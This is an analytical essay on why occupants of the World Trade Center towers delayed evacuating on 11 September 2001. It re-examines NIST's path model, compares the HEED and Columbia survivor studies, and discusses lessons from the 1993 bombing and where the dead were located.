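The error term covers whatever the six factors don't explain. The coefficients are in standard deviations, which measure how much people differ from one another. For example, an increase of one standard deviation in actions went with an increase of 0.47 standard deviations in delay. The table gives the coefficients for all four equations, with the North Tower's first and the South Tower's second. An asterisk marks a coefficient that the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

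| Predictor | Perceived risk | Information sought | Actions | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental cues | 0.38 / 0.30 | 0.21 / 0.25 | 0.27 / 0.20 | 0.29 / 0.13 |
| Floor | 0.37 / 0.49 | 0.21 / 0.11* | 0.41 / 0.36 | −0.17 / −0.19 |
| Information received | 0.14 / 0.12 | 0.01* / 0.07* | 0.05* / 0.07 | 0.20 / 0.23 |
| Perceived risk | – | 0.15 / 0.17 | 0.08 / 0.23 | −0.02* / 0.05* |
| Information sought | – | – | 0.20 / 0.17 | 0.10 / 0.11 |
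| Actions | – | – | – | 0.47 / 0.51 |
| Explained variance | 55% / 59% | 25% / 25% | 68% / 69% | 49% / 56% |

Averill and colleagues use these figures to describe a main process. In the North Tower, strong cues and being on a high floor led people to look for more information, which led them to get ready to leave, and getting ready delayed their start. The process was the same in the South Tower, except that strong cues and being on a high floor also made people think others were in danger, which led them both to look for information and to get ready.

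The route through information-seeking is plausible, but it is one of the weakest in the model. The strength of an indirect route is the product of the coefficients along it. In the North Tower, the route from cues through information-seeking and actions to delay comes to 0.21 × 0.20 × 0.47, or 0.02. The route through actions alone comes to 0.13, and the direct effect of cues on delay is 0.29. For someone one standard deviation above the average on cues, the "main process" through information-seeking would have added about ten seconds to the delay.

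The link between looking for information and taking actions is also partly true by definition, because asking a colleague what had happened could raise a person's score on both variables. Few of the nine actions are preparations to leave, and one of them, continuing to work, is closer to the opposite.

### What "minimal" means in minutes

The direct effect of seeking information was about two minutes of extra delay in each tower. Averill and colleagues call this effect minimal, but the median delays were only three and four minutes. The coefficient of 0.10 looks small beside 0.47, but a person either looked for information or didn't, and going from one to the other is a change of more than two standard deviations (1 ÷ 0.44). The standard deviation of delay in the North Tower was 8.34 minutes, so the direct effect there is 0.10 × 8.34 ÷ 0.44, or 1.9 minutes. The same calculation for the South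 Tower gives 2.0 minutes.

People who looked for information also did more other things before leaving. Including this indirect effect, the total delay associated with looking for information was 3.7 minutes in the North Tower and 3.5 minutes in the South Tower.

As with the average delays, a few very long waits may account for much of this difference. An average of two minutes could mean that everyone who looked for information lost about two minutes, or that most lost a few seconds and one in eight lost a quarter of an hour.

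### A problem with the fit

Averill and colleagues call the shares of variance that their model explains "extraordinarily high" for a study of evacuation. These shares are probably much too high, because some of the published figures are inconsistent with one another.

The appendix gives a correlation of 0.46 between floor and delay in the North Tower, but the same survey found average delays of 5.7 minutes on the lower floors and 4.8 minutes on the middle ones. A correlation of 0.46 would mean that people on the 60th floor waited about six minutes longer on average than people on the 20th.

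The likely explanation is that the researchers fitted their equations without a constant. An ordinary regression includes one, so it can explain how people differ from the average. Without a constant, everything is measured from zero, and any two quantities that are usually well above zero appear to be related. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, this method would give a correlation of about 0.48 between floor and delay even if they were unrelated, and the published figure is 0.46. For floor and perceived risk, it would give 0.68 if they were unrelated, and the published figure is 0.67.

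The printed equations have no constant. This alone proves little, because researchers often omit the constant after subtracting the averages from their data, but the correlations suggest that nobody subtracted the averages here.

If this is right, a model that predicted 5.61 minutes for everybody in the North Tower would "explain" 31 per cent of the variance in delay. On the ordinary measure, the 49 per cent for the North Tower would fall to about 26, and the 56 per cent for the South Tower to about 31, which would still be respectable for a survey of this kind. The 25 per cent for the information-seeking equation is no better than the result of assuming that everyone was equally likely to look.

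Removing the averages from the North Tower correlations lowers the correlation between cues and looking for information from 0.45 to about 0.1, and the correlation between perceived risk and looking for information from 0.43 to roughly zero. The correlations with delay fall less, from 0.44 to 0.2 for looking for information and from 0.64 to 0.4 for actions. Refitting the delay equation with these lower correlations leaves the coefficient for information sought at about 0.10, which still corresponds to two minutes of delay.

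After recalculation, there is still evidence that people who looked for information left later, though it is weaker than it seemed. Little of the evidence that cues and fear made them look remains. The recalculations use figures rounded to two decimal places, so a proper check would require the original survey data.

The same problem would explain a disagreement within the NIST study. In the model of delay, people on higher floors left sooner. But in a separate model of time spent on the stairs, Averill and colleagues found that being higher up lengthened the delay, with a coefficient of 0.58. Floor was the only predictor of delay in that model, and without a constant its coefficient had to be positive because delays can't be negative.

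### What the other studies found

Kuligowski and Mileti (2009), in *Modeling Pre-Evacuation Delay by Occupants in World Trade Center Towers*, applied path analysis to NIST's telephone interviews. Like NIST, they reported that people waited longer if they had noticed more cues, were on a lower floor, had more information, saw more risk, looked for information or did more before leaving. They concluded that theories of how communities evacuate also hold for building fires. Because they used the same interviews, their results do not independently confirm NIST's.

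Independent evidence from the HEED interviews supports the same conclusion. Galea and colleagues counted 469 tasks that 119 people in the North Tower did before leaving. Of these, 175 were attempts to get information, most often by looking around (64) or asking friends and colleagues (44). The other 294 were actions, nearly half of which were collecting belongings. People who did more tasks tended to take longer to leave (correlation 0.51).

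Some people did only one kind of task, so information-seeking can be compared with other activities. The table gives the average response time in minutes, with the number of people in brackets.

| Number of tasks | Information tasks only | Actions only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 (11) | 1.8 (11) |
| One | 4.0 (5) | 2.9 (11) |
| Two | 4.0 (3) | 4.0 (6) |
| Three | 6.0 (2) | 4.0 (2) |

One attempt to get information was associated with an extra 2.2 minutes of delay, close to NIST's direct effect, and one action with an extra 1.1 minutes. Asking what happened might take longer than picking up a bag, since the answer may lead to another question. But only ten people in the table looked for information and did nothing else. Galea and colleagues also had to use the upper end of each person's time band, and the shortest bands ended at one, four and eight minutes. The figures are therefore maximum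 times, and some of the jump from 1.8 to 4.0 minutes may come from the width of the bands.

HEED's researchers also reported that people who sought information took between 1.5 and 2.6 times as long to respond as people who did not. The table's figures of 4.0 and 1.8 give a ratio of 2.2, which is within that range.

In the Columbia study, Gershon and colleagues grouped phone calls, work tasks, gathering belongings, collecting safety equipment and asking for permission together as delaying behaviours, and did not report an odds ratio for information-seeking alone. Their main results on individuals appear below. An odds ratio above 1 means that people in the group had higher odds of starting late.

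| Group | Odds ratio for a late start | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Did two or more delaying behaviours | 3.10 | 2.43 to 3.97 |
| Found exits blocked by debris | 2.16 | 1.17 to 3.99 |
| Saw fire | 2.01 | 1.17 to 3.77 |
| Had military, emergency or security experience | 1.76 | 1.30 to 2.38 |
| Belonged to a fire safety team | 1.67 | 1.22 to 2.28 |
| Saw damage to walls or ceilings | 1.48 | 1.07 to 2.04 |
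| Left in a crowd under an emergent leader | 1.47 | 1.14 to 1.90 |
| Followed a group | 1.46 | 1.13 to 1.88 |
| Had a disability or medical condition | 1.42 | 1.08 to 1.86 |
| Was older than 44 | 1.40 | 1.11 to 1.78 |

If 40% of other people started late, an odds ratio of 3.10 would mean that 67% of people with two or more delaying behaviours did. The difference is large but unsurprising, because each of these behaviours takes time.

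The ratio of 1.46 for following a group is smaller but more interesting, because following takes no time in itself. Groups may have taken longer to agree, as they seem to have done in 1993. People who left in the tenth minute may also have had more groups to follow than people who left in the first. Either explanation would produce a ratio above 1.

### Why stronger signs of danger went with longer waits

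In NIST's model, people who saw more signs of danger left later, which is the opposite of what one might expect. The effect is large. In the North Tower, each step up the three-point scale of cues was associated with roughly three more minutes of waiting. The Columbia results for fire, debris and damaged walls are similar.

The simplest explanation is that some of the cues were also obstacles. Debris across an exit, for example, is a sign of danger but can also keep people from leaving. Smoke or flames had held back three of the five latest starters in HEED's North Tower sample. This would also explain why the coefficient was more than twice as large in the North Tower (0.29) as in the South Tower (0.13), which was undamaged for the first sixteen minutes.

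Obstacles cannot explain the whole effect, since cues were still associated with some extra delay in the South Tower. People there may have spent more time looking at the fire in the North Tower because there was more to see. Some may also have stopped to comfort colleagues upset by it.

Waiting longer could also have caused people to notice more cues. NIST asked people what they had noticed at any point before they started to leave, so somebody who stayed for ten minutes had more time to notice falling debris or the smell of fuel than somebody who left within one. Averill and colleagues make this argument in their model of the stairs, which treats delay as a cause of cues, with a coefficient of 0.17. They suggest that conditions got worse over time, so people who started later were more likely to encounter bad conditions. They do not apply the same reasoning to their model of delay, which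 uses cues to explain waiting.

HEED's results fit a mixture of these explanations. On floors 61 to 90 of the North Tower, unusually few people left within a minute or took more than eight minutes to leave. Galea and colleagues think that the force of the crash stopped people there from reacting at once, but also gave them less reason to linger. If so, strong cues delayed the earliest departures but shortened the longest delays, and a single coefficient for cues cannot represent both effects.

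### Whether people who saw more danger left sooner

Gershon and colleagues found that people who took the situation seriously from the outset had 3.78 times the odds of starting to leave early (95 per cent confidence interval 2.93 to 4.88). This is hard to reconcile with NIST's model, in which perceived risk had no direct effect on delay but lengthened it indirectly, because people who thought others were in danger did more before leaving. The indirect effects add up to 0.07 in the North Tower and 0.15 in the South Tower. In line with that model, Kuligowski and Mileti list seeing the event as more serious among the predictors of a longer wait.

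Two more analyses support Columbia's result. According to Kinateder and colleagues' review, Day, Hulse and Galea (2013), in *Response Phase Behaviours and Response Time Predictors*, found an odds ratio of 1.44 for responding early among people who felt more at risk. If that ratio applies to each point on HEED's seven-point scale, as seems likely, a person who rated the risk at 7 had about three times the odds of responding early as a person who rated it at 4. In Sherman and colleagues' 2011 regression, people who took the situation less seriously waited longer and did more before leaving, the reverse of NIST's result.

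Most of this disagreement probably arises because the questions covered different periods. Columbia and Sherman asked what people thought at first, while NIST asked about the whole period until they reached the stairwell door. In the North Tower, 48 per cent of survivors recalled thinking at first that others' lives were in danger, but the variable in the model averages 63 per cent. In the South Tower the figures are 52 and 67 per cent. Some people therefore seem to have become afraid for others while they waited, and those who waited longest had the most time to do so. In HEED, too, McConnell and colleagues found that people rated the risk higher when they set off than when the plane hit.

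NIST's researchers say they used the question about danger to other people because the answers about danger to oneself varied too little to be useful. But while fear for oneself is mainly a reason to leave, fear for other people gives a person reasons to stay, such as finding a colleague or ringing a spouse who works in the other tower.

Columbia's large odds ratio has its own weakness, because the answer that 49 per cent of respondents chose combined thinking the event serious with thinking they would have to leave immediately. People who thought they had to leave immediately naturally left sooner than others, so the ratio partly measures whether people acted on their intentions. Sherman's and Day's results are less open to this objection, but they are also more modest.

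The missing constant also affects these results. Subtracting the averages reduces the correlation between perceived risk and delay in the North Tower from 0.47 to about 0.05, and the correlation between perceived risk and actions disappears. NIST's data then barely support the idea that fear made people leave later. The remaining evidence suggests that people who recognised the danger early left somewhat sooner, but it comes from people who already knew the towers had fallen when they gave their accounts.

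### What survivors' memories can show

Random errors in the times that survivors recalled would mostly make differences between groups harder to detect. Errors shaped by survivors' own explanations for their delay are worse, because they can exaggerate the link between seeking information and leaving late. Someone who remembers asking questions before leaving may assume it took a while, and report ten minutes when it was four.

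NIST's figures for information-seeking are also inconsistent. In the study's main account, 18 per cent of South Tower survivors looked for information, but the average in the path model implies 29 per cent. The North Tower figure is 28 per cent in both. If 29 per cent is right, survivors of the two towers were about equally likely to look for information, and the survey conflicts less sharply with Kuligowski's interviews than it seemed to.

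The most serious difficulty is separating the effect of seeking information from the effect of still being in the building, since people who stayed longer had more time to seek or receive it. Being told something unasked takes almost no time, so it should delay people much less than going to find out. Yet in NIST's data the coefficient for receiving information is 0.20 in the North Tower and 0.23 in the South, twice the coefficient for seeking it. This is about five extra minutes for people who received information and two for people who sought it.

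People who heard news probably left later because those still on their floors after several minutes had more chances to hear it. The news itself could also have kept people there, by reassuring them or giving them something to discuss, as announcements did in the South Tower. But the loudspeakers in the North Tower hardly worked, and the gap is just as large there. If staying longer can produce a five-minute difference for hearing news, which takes no time, it could easily produce much of the two-minute difference for looking for it.

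Even an exact measurement of how much later people left after looking for information would not show what they would have done if they had not looked. The people who left without asking anything were probably sure at once. The 11 people in HEED who did nothing before leaving, and needed less than two minutes, are therefore a poor guide to how a puzzled person would have behaved with nobody to ask. The woman in the classroom on the 55th floor, for example, might have stayed much longer without the discussion.

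Looking for information probably took a minute or two for those who did it, but nobody knows how long the same people would have waited if they had been unable to look. The survivor studies can measure the time people spent looking, but not whether it made them leave later.

### What would settle it

NIST's existing survey data could partly test whether finding an answer helped people decide. About 120 of the North Tower respondents looked for information, and about 50 of them could not find what they wanted. The path model does not distinguish these 50 from the rest. If finding an answer helped, those who found one should have left sooner than those who did not. The groups are small, and people on the worst-hit floors may have been less likely to find an answer, but the comparison would at least be between people who all wanted information.

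An experiment could test this better by randomly assigning who can get information. Researchers could set off an unannounced alarm on many floors of an office building. On some floors, people who called the front desk or checked the screens would get a clear explanation. On others, they would get no answer. On a third set, everyone would hear the explanation immediately, without having to ask. Cameras would record when each person left. If people left sooner where they could get an answer than where they could not, looking for information would have helped them, even though it took time. Departure times on the floors where everyone heard the explanation immediately would show how much of the delay a good message can remove.

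The researchers would need a lot of floors. Delays in the towers varied so much that detecting a two-minute difference would take around 270 people in each group even if everyone decided independently, and people on the same floor influence each other. An alarm is also a much weaker sign of danger than a lurching building, and no ethics committee would let researchers simulate anything close to that.

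Recordings of a real emergency would avoid this problem. Cameras on office floors, time-stamped telephone records and door-card data would show when each person first noticed something, asked about it, got an answer and left. Researchers could then compare a person who asked a question in the third minute with colleagues who were still there at that point and had not asked, and see who left first. Everyone in the comparison would have waited equally long, so early leavers would not have the advantage they have in the surveys. The recordings would also include people who did not get out.

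## What people had learned from the 1993 bombing and earlier alarms

About one in six of the survivors in NIST's telephone survey had been at the World Trade Center on 26 February 1993, when terrorists set off a bomb in the car park beneath it. NIST's model of delay does not include this experience among its six factors, but survivors from both towers mentioned it when they explained what they did in 2001. Some said they left quickly because of it, and at least one waited because of it.

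### The bombing

The bomb contained at least 450 kg of explosive. It went off at 12:18 p.m., killed six people and started an intense fire in the basement levels. Smoke spread to four of the complex's seven buildings. In the North Tower it rose through the lift shafts and stairwells so fast that within about a minute people on the 44th floor could see only a foot ahead. The bombing injured 1,042 people, according to Averill and colleagues, but the blast itself injured only 15. Most of the others had breathed in smoke, but none died of it, because the basement held little that could burn and the smoke thinned as it spread.

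The explosion also disabled the emergency communication system. Fahy and Proulx note in their review of earlier research that no fire or building official ordered an evacuation or told people which stairs to use. Many people set off early anyway, down crowded, smoky stairs. The emergency lighting in the stairwells lost all power after about an hour and a quarter. People from the upper floors took one and a half to three hours to get out.

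About 50,000 people left the two towers on the day of the 1993 bombing. Averill and colleagues say that most of the whole complex's estimated 150,000 occupants left, while Fahy (1995), in *Study of Occupant Behavior During the World Trade Center Evacuation*, puts the number at over 100,000.

### Four hours or six

Sources disagree about how long it took to evacuate the towers. Averill and colleagues say that everyone was off the tenants' floors by 4 p.m., a little under four hours after the explosion. Gershon and colleagues say that firefighters making a final sweep found workers still at their desks six hours after the order to evacuate. ISHN, a trade magazine on workplace safety, says it took six hours to evacuate most of the occupants.

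These statements cannot all be right as written. The four-hour figure seems the best supported, since it comes with a clock time and is part of a detailed account of how the firefighters searched the towers. The Columbia team's six-hour figure comes from one sentence in an introduction and is measured from an order that, according to Fahy and Proulx, nobody gave. ISHN's version is hard to reconcile with a descent of at most three hours from the top floors.

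Still, workers at their desks would be an oddly specific detail to invent. Firefighters had to search on foot and needed more than two hours to climb to the 100th floor, so they could easily have missed a few people the first time. After four hours the tenants' floors were probably almost empty, with perhaps a handful of people still working.

Others were willing to leave but took hours to get out. A group of kindergarten children and several adults spent about five hours in a stalled lift in the South Tower, and rescuers freed the last lift passengers at about 8 p.m. A man who used a wheelchair took six hours to get down from the 69th floor.

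### How people decided to leave in 1993

Dennis Wenger and other sociologists studied the 1993 evacuation soon afterwards and, according to Fahy and Proulx, found a great deal of milling and no panic. They explained this partly by people being with co-workers and friends, and partly by people not thinking the explosion was particularly severe. The second reason is surprising given the smoke, but it fits the 2001 interviews, in which many people knew that something serious had happened but did not feel in danger themselves.

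The same researchers also used the bombing to test emergent norm theory, which holds that people in an unfamiliar situation mill until they agree on what to do. In the first week of May 1993, Vigo, Aguirre and Wenger (1998) surveyed 415 people who worked at the Center, and used regression to predict how soon each had left. The theory predicts that larger groups take longer to agree, and that people who know one another well do too, because they have more to talk over and are less willing to leave separately. The survey supported both predictions. The researchers also found that the effect of group size depended on how well the members knew one another, which the theory had not predicted.

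This survey has some advantages over the later ones. The researchers questioned people within ten weeks rather than after two years or more, and both buildings were still standing, so nobody was looking back on a decision they now knew had saved their life. Like the 2001 studies, though, it has the weakness that people who stay longer have more time to gather companions.

Fahy and Proulx (1997), in *Human Behavior In The World Trade Center Evacuation*, sent their survey only to the roughly 1,600 employees and tenants on the towers' fire safety teams, and just over 400 replied. The answers of these wardens and searchers are good evidence of how the safety plan worked without communications, but a poor guide to how long ordinary office workers waited.

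NIST's survey provides a rough comparison between the towers, though it relies on memories about ten years old. Interviewers asked people who had been there during the 1993 bombing whether they had left at once or waited, and whether they now thought that had been the right decision.

| | North Tower | South Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Had been there in 1993 | 64 people | 59 people |
| Left at once in 1993 | 60% (38) | 31% (17) |
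| Waited in 1993 | 30% (20) | 69% (39) |
| Thought they had decided rightly | 95% (53) | 75% (42) |

The bomb did more damage to the North Tower, and people there were twice as likely to leave at once. Fewer people in the South Tower were satisfied with their decision, perhaps because more of them had waited, as Averill and colleagues suggest. But most of those who waited in either tower had no regrets. Only 14 people in the South Tower thought they had been wrong, so at least 25 of the 39 who had waited there were content to have done so. In the North Tower, at most three of the 20 who had waited thought it was a mistake.

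Nobody died in the 1993 bombing because they waited in an office, so people who were inclined to wait had no strong reason to leave sooner in a later emergency.

### What the Port Authority changed

The Port Authority spent about $250 million on repairs and safety improvements. The table lists some of the main changes, the failures they were meant to correct, and what happened in 2001.

| Problem in 1993 | Change | Outcome in 2001 |
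|---|---|---|
| Stairwell lighting failed after about 75 minutes | Several power supplies, batteries in every other light, luminous paint on handrails and steps | North Tower lights failed after about 72 minutes, when the South Tower fell; the paint still glowed |
| Communication system failed | New alarm system with spare control panels and several places to make announcements from | Few people in the North Tower heard any announcement |
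| No quick way to carry people who could not walk | Evacuation chairs, free to tenants who asked | A man reached the street from the 69th floor in 90 minutes |
| People stuck in lifts for up to eight hours | Modern controls, better intercoms and lights | Work half finished; North Tower lifts stopped |
| Wardens had no central guidance | Torches, whistles, hats and special training; drills held with the Fire Department | Wardens hurried some floors out, but few survivors named them as a source of help |

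Of these changes, the evacuation chair has the best evidence behind it. In 1993 colleagues bounced the man from the 69th floor down to the 43rd in his electric wheelchair, and others carried him the rest of the way on a stretcher. The journey took six hours. In 2001 ten people took him down from the same floor in the evacuation chair. He told a reporter that he would not have made it without the chair and the people who carried it. The timing supports this, since the North Tower stood for only 102 minutes after it was hit.

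In NIST's survey, 33 per cent of North Tower survivors and 17 per cent of South Tower survivors said the luminous paint markings had helped them. Averill and colleagues think the figure was higher in the North Tower because its lights went out, and because many people in the South Tower took lifts and never saw the paint. The markings were most useful where the stairs stopped and people had to find their way along a corridor with many doors.

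The lighting lasted about as long as it had in 1993, though it failed for a very different reason. The failure mattered less in 2001 because most people had left by then. In Fahy and Proulx's collection of published accounts, 136 of the 211 North Tower survivors whose exit time is known were outside before the South Tower fell.

The new communications system was the least successful change. It had spare parts and three separate sets of cables, but the crash still disabled it in most of the North Tower. Only 14 per cent of North Tower survivors and 10 per cent of South Tower survivors noticed a fire alarm at any stage.

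Most of the evidence on drills is people's opinions of them. Among survivors who had received training, 66 per cent in the North Tower and 60 per cent in the South said it had been somewhat or very helpful on the day. National Research Council Canada's *WTC Disaster Shows Value of Evacuation Drills* cites the success of the evacuation as evidence of their value. About 70 per cent of NIST's respondents said they knew the evacuation procedure, but they gave different answers when interviewers asked what it was. Some said to wait in the hallway for instructions, some to go down a few flights and wait, and some to meet outside for a head count.

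### Why the 2001 evacuation was faster

Many writers credit the changes made after the 1993 bombing for the speed of the 2001 evacuation. EHS Today's *1993 WTC Bombing Probably Saved Lives on 9/11* (2004) reports that researchers at Columbia pointed to better evacuation plans, signs and stairwell lighting. *Collective Behavior In the September 11, 2001 Evacuation*, a paper from the Disaster Research Center, also says the improvements contributed. ISHN compares an evacuation time of six hours in 1993 with two hours in 2001.

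The difference in evacuation times between 1993 and 2001 is weak evidence that the safety changes worked, because the towers held nearly three times as many people in 1993. Averill and colleagues used computer models to estimate how long a tower with undamaged stairs would take to empty. The minimum was 52 to 71 minutes with 8,800 people inside, about as many as on 11 September, and 114 to 142 minutes with 25,500, about as many as each tower held in 1993. The larger number of people could therefore account for about an hour of the difference without any improvement in lights, signs or training. Smoke and darkness in the 1993 stairwells would have added more. The paint and the chairs did help people, but nobody has shown how many minutes the changes saved overall.

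The changes made after the 1993 bombing also had little to do with the time before people reached the stairs. Better lights and handrails help people who have already decided to leave. Of the main changes, only the warden training, the drills and the announcement system could have shortened the wait in the offices. On 11 September the announcement system failed in one tower, and in the other it was used to advise people to go back to their offices.

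In 1993 tens of thousands of people emptied both towers without an order, but the Port Authority kept its basic plan of phased evacuation, and the drills still taught people to wait for instructions. Gershon and colleagues say that full-scale evacuation drills were rare in tall buildings generally before 2001, and Pauls, in *Have We Learned the Evacuation Lessons?*, says that evacuation was not a prominent topic of discussion until then.

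### What survivors took from 1993

Most people in the towers in 2001 had not experienced the 1993 bombing. A quarter of NIST's respondents in each tower had started work there before it, but only 16 per cent had been present on the day. Turnover was high, and the median survivor had worked in the North Tower for two years or in the South Tower for three. Some newer employees had heard about the bombing, however. In the published accounts, 18 people who had not been there in 1993 said it was on their minds as they evacuated.

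People who had been through the 1993 bombing drew opposite conclusions from it. Of two such survivors from floors in the 70s of the North Tower, one thought that their response in 1993 "wasn't sufficient", saw no purpose in staying, and meant to get out as quickly as possible. The other wanted to wait for directions from the loudspeakers, an alarm or a person, and gave this as the main reason for staying longer on the floor. Those directions were unlikely to come because most of the loudspeakers were not working.

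Some people had also learned to distrust the Port Authority. The South Tower survivor who was angry at the announcement to go back had left in 1993 with a group who didn't know where they were going, and said that without that experience they might have listened and stayed. The communication system had failed in 1993, so people who came away distrusting it were probably reacting to the lack of announcements as much as to bad advice. Averill and colleagues report that several survivors had lost confidence in announcements "or the lack thereof".

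Experience also affected what people thought had happened. The fire monitor on the 60th floor mistook the crash for another bomb, but he was right about the danger. The 1993 bombing gave him and the long-serving workers on the 32nd floor of the South Tower a serious explanation that newer colleagues might have taken longer to think of.

In the Columbia survey, 26 per cent of respondents thought they could use the roof as a way out. The response to the 1993 bombing may have encouraged this false belief, because helicopters landed lift technicians on the roof while the stairs were still full of people coming down. In 2001 anyone trying to reach the roof would have met locked doors, one of which only the control room could open. In its training, the Port Authority told people to go down but did not tell them not to go up.

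Fahy and Proulx conclude from the published accounts that most people with experience of 1993 felt an urgent need to leave immediately. Their counts only modestly support this. Of the 435 survivors, 41 had been there in 1993. Three of the 41 said it had helped them decide to leave at once, and five had kept escape kits at work, with items such as torches, masks and water. The rest may have felt the same without telling a reporter. But journalists choose whom to quote, and they may have favoured people who had learned from 1993 because their escapes made good stories.

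### Whether anybody has tested it

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of whether people who had been there in 1993 left sooner than people who had not. Averill and colleagues counted and quoted people who had been there in 1993, but did not report their delays separately. Gershon and colleagues included a previous evacuation of the building as one of ten items in a scale of knowledge and experience. Most of the other items covered matters such as the number of stairwells and the location of exits. The scale as a whole had no detectable relationship with how soon people left, but that is very little evidence about any one item. Fahy and Proulx ran no statistical tests on the published accounts, because the people in them were not a representative sample.

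NIST's data would allow a test, but not a sensitive one. In the North Tower, it would compare 64 people with about 376. Delays there varied so much that the two groups' averages would have to differ by about three minutes, the median delay on most floors, for the test to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Using the logarithms of the times, as NIST did when it compared floors, would make the test more sensitive.

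A difference would also be hard to interpret. People who had been there in 1993 had worked in the towers for at least eight and a half years, so they were probably older and more senior than the rest, and more likely to be wardens. Senior managers tended to act early, but older people and members of fire safety teams tended to start late. A fair test would have to compare people of similar age, rank and duties, and few of the 64 people would match on all three.

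The quotations show that experience of the 1993 bombing could speed up or delay a person's evacuation. If both effects were common, they would partly cancel out in an average, so a test could find no difference even if the bombing had strongly affected individuals. It would be more useful to compare people by what they did in 1993, since those who waited then and thought they had been right had the best reason to wait again. NIST asked people what they had done and whether they thought it had been right, but only 59 of its respondents in the two towers had waited in 1993.

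### False alarms and docked pay

The towers had also had lesser alarms. On 3 August 1977 a Puerto Rican nationalist group, the F.A.L.N., set off two bombs in midtown Manhattan, killing one person. Somebody telephoned a television station at 9:45 a.m. with a specific threat against the World Trade Center, but the towers did not empty until after noon. About 35,000 people left. There was no bomb, and both towers reopened shortly after 3 p.m.

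Averill and colleagues report that many people were reluctant to leave that day because they had lost wages for leaving during earlier incidents. This reason for delay differs from disbelief or a lack of information, since someone who thinks a threat is probably a hoax and expects to lose part of a day's pay by leaving may stay even if they understand the situation well.

This probably had little effect in 2001. Only 4 per cent of NIST's North Tower respondents, and one person in the South Tower, had worked there since 1975, so very few can have had their own pay docked in the 1970s. Few people in the Columbia survey said worries about their job or a false alarm had made them reluctant to leave.

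Routine alarms were much more recent than the 1993 bombing. Fire engines sometimes came eight times a day, and anyone who worked there would have learned that sirens usually meant nothing. Even one call each working day would have added up to more than 2,000 between the two attacks, and none of those calls required everyone to leave. The drills, held every six months, gave people more practice in hearing an alarm and going back to work. ISHN says the drills sometimes irritated or amused them.

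Experience of false alarms probably mattered most where the signs of danger were weak. A person in the North Tower who felt the floor tilt had no similar false alarms to compare it with. But someone at an inside desk in the South Tower who heard a thud and then sirens had heard sirens hundreds of times before, and could reasonably have carried on working for a minute or two.

The survivor studies cannot show whether people had stopped trusting the fire alarm, because so few heard it. Less than 5 per cent of North Tower survivors and less than 1 per cent of South Tower survivors said it was why they decided to leave. One survivor had got down to about the 25th floor of the South Tower when a loudspeaker announcement said that the building was OK and everyone should go back to their offices. The general alarm then sounded, and the survivor took it as a reason to leave "even quicker".

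## Whether the delay cost lives

Whether a few minutes' delay mattered depended mostly on where a person was. Nobody above the 91st floor of the North Tower could get out, however fast they moved. Most people lower in that tower had time to spare. People on the top floors of the South Tower had three stairwells and a lift service until 9:02:59, and almost no way out afterwards.

### Where the dead were

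Averill and colleagues worked out the probable location of nearly all of the 2,749 people who died at the World Trade Center, using their interviews, newspaper profiles, memorial websites and the badge list. The total excludes the ten hijackers.

| Group | Deaths |
|---|---|
| North Tower, floor 92 and above | 1,355 |
| North Tower, floor 91 and below | 107 |
| South Tower, floor 78 and above when the second plane hit | 619 |
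| South Tower, below floor 78 | 11 |
| Below the struck floors, tower unknown | 30 |
| Inside one of the towers, floor unknown | 24 |
| Emergency responders | 421 |
| Passengers and crew of the two planes | 147 |
| Bystanders and people from nearby buildings | 18 |
| No information | 17 |

About half of all the dead were in the top of the North Tower. Some of the other locations are partly guesswork, because the researchers assumed, without evidence to the contrary, that people had been on their usual work floor when their building was hit. This assumption is fair for the North Tower, hit at 8:46, but weaker for the South Tower, hit at 9:03, after thousands of people had started to leave.

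One radio message suggests that the figure of 11 may be too low. Minutes before the South Tower fell, a police officer on a floor in the 20s reported that he was having trouble climbing because so many people were coming down. Nobody knows where those people had started or whether they got out. If many of them died, they must be counted elsewhere in the table, perhaps among the 619, because the researchers placed them at desks they had already left.

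### Below the crash in the North Tower

About 7,500 people got out of the North Tower, so the 107 who died on its lower floors were between 1 and 2 per cent of those with a possible way out. Delay can account for only some of these deaths, although Averill and colleagues write in their list of findings that some people delayed or interrupted their evacuation, "resulting in over 100 deaths". When they discuss the deaths, they give three likely reasons for the majority of them: debris had trapped people on their floors, people had emergency duties in the building, or people had started to leave exceptionally late. They do not say how many of the 107 died for each reason.

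"Exceptionally late" here means much later than the typical wait of three to five minutes. Survivors came down the North Tower's stairs at an average of 1.3 floors a minute, including stops. At that pace, someone on the 91st floor needed about 70 minutes to reach the ground. The tower stood for 102 minutes after the crash, so that person could have waited half an hour and still got out. Most people that high in the tower started to leave within ten minutes, and the survivors from floors 77 to 91 were out, on average, 70 minutes after first noticing the crash.

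The Port Authority employees on the 64th floor of the North Tower, whom the police had given contradictory advice, show how delay could use up the time needed to escape. They needed about 49 minutes to walk down at the average pace. When an officer told them to leave at 9:31, they had 57 minutes before the tower fell. According to Averill and colleagues, people on that floor did not start down until the South Tower fell, which left them 29 minutes, enough to cover about 38 floors.

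Others lost time after reaching the stairs. Firefighters and building staff sent people who had trouble walking to a rest floor, somewhere between floors 12 and 20, so that faster people could pass. A battalion chief who later came across it described forty, fifty or sixty people sitting and waiting, many of them friends or strangers who had stayed to help. He ordered them out at about 10:21, seven minutes before the collapse, and it is unclear how many escaped. People with impaired mobility do not seem to be overrepresented among the 107, which suggests that many did. Any deaths in this group would count as deaths from delay, but not from milling, since these people had left their offices long before.

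### Sixteen minutes above the 78th floor

About 75 per cent of the people who were above the 78th floor of the South Tower at 8:46 had got below it by the time the second plane hit. The 619 who died and the 18 who later escaped were roughly the other quarter, which implies that about 2,500 people had been up there and some 1,900 came down in time.

People in the South Tower had sixteen and a half minutes between the two crashes, and how long they could wait depended on how fast they could walk. The table shows the latest a person could leave, in minutes after the first crash, and still reach the 77th floor, just below the damage, by the second crash at 9:02:59. The slowest pace is the North Tower's average. The other two come from Galea and colleagues, who cite 2.5 floors a minute for high-rise drills with good flow, and 4.2 for men aged 30 to 50 walking down one or two clear flights.

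| Starting floor | 1.3 floors a minute | 2.5 floors a minute | 4.2 floors a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 10 | 13 | 15 |
| 95 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| 105 | Not possible | 5 | 10 |

On floors 43 to 76, a quarter of survivors took ten minutes or more to leave. If people on the 95th floor had behaved in the same way and walked at the pace of a good drill, the quarter who waited that long would have been trapped, although the same delay made no difference to anyone on the 50th floor.

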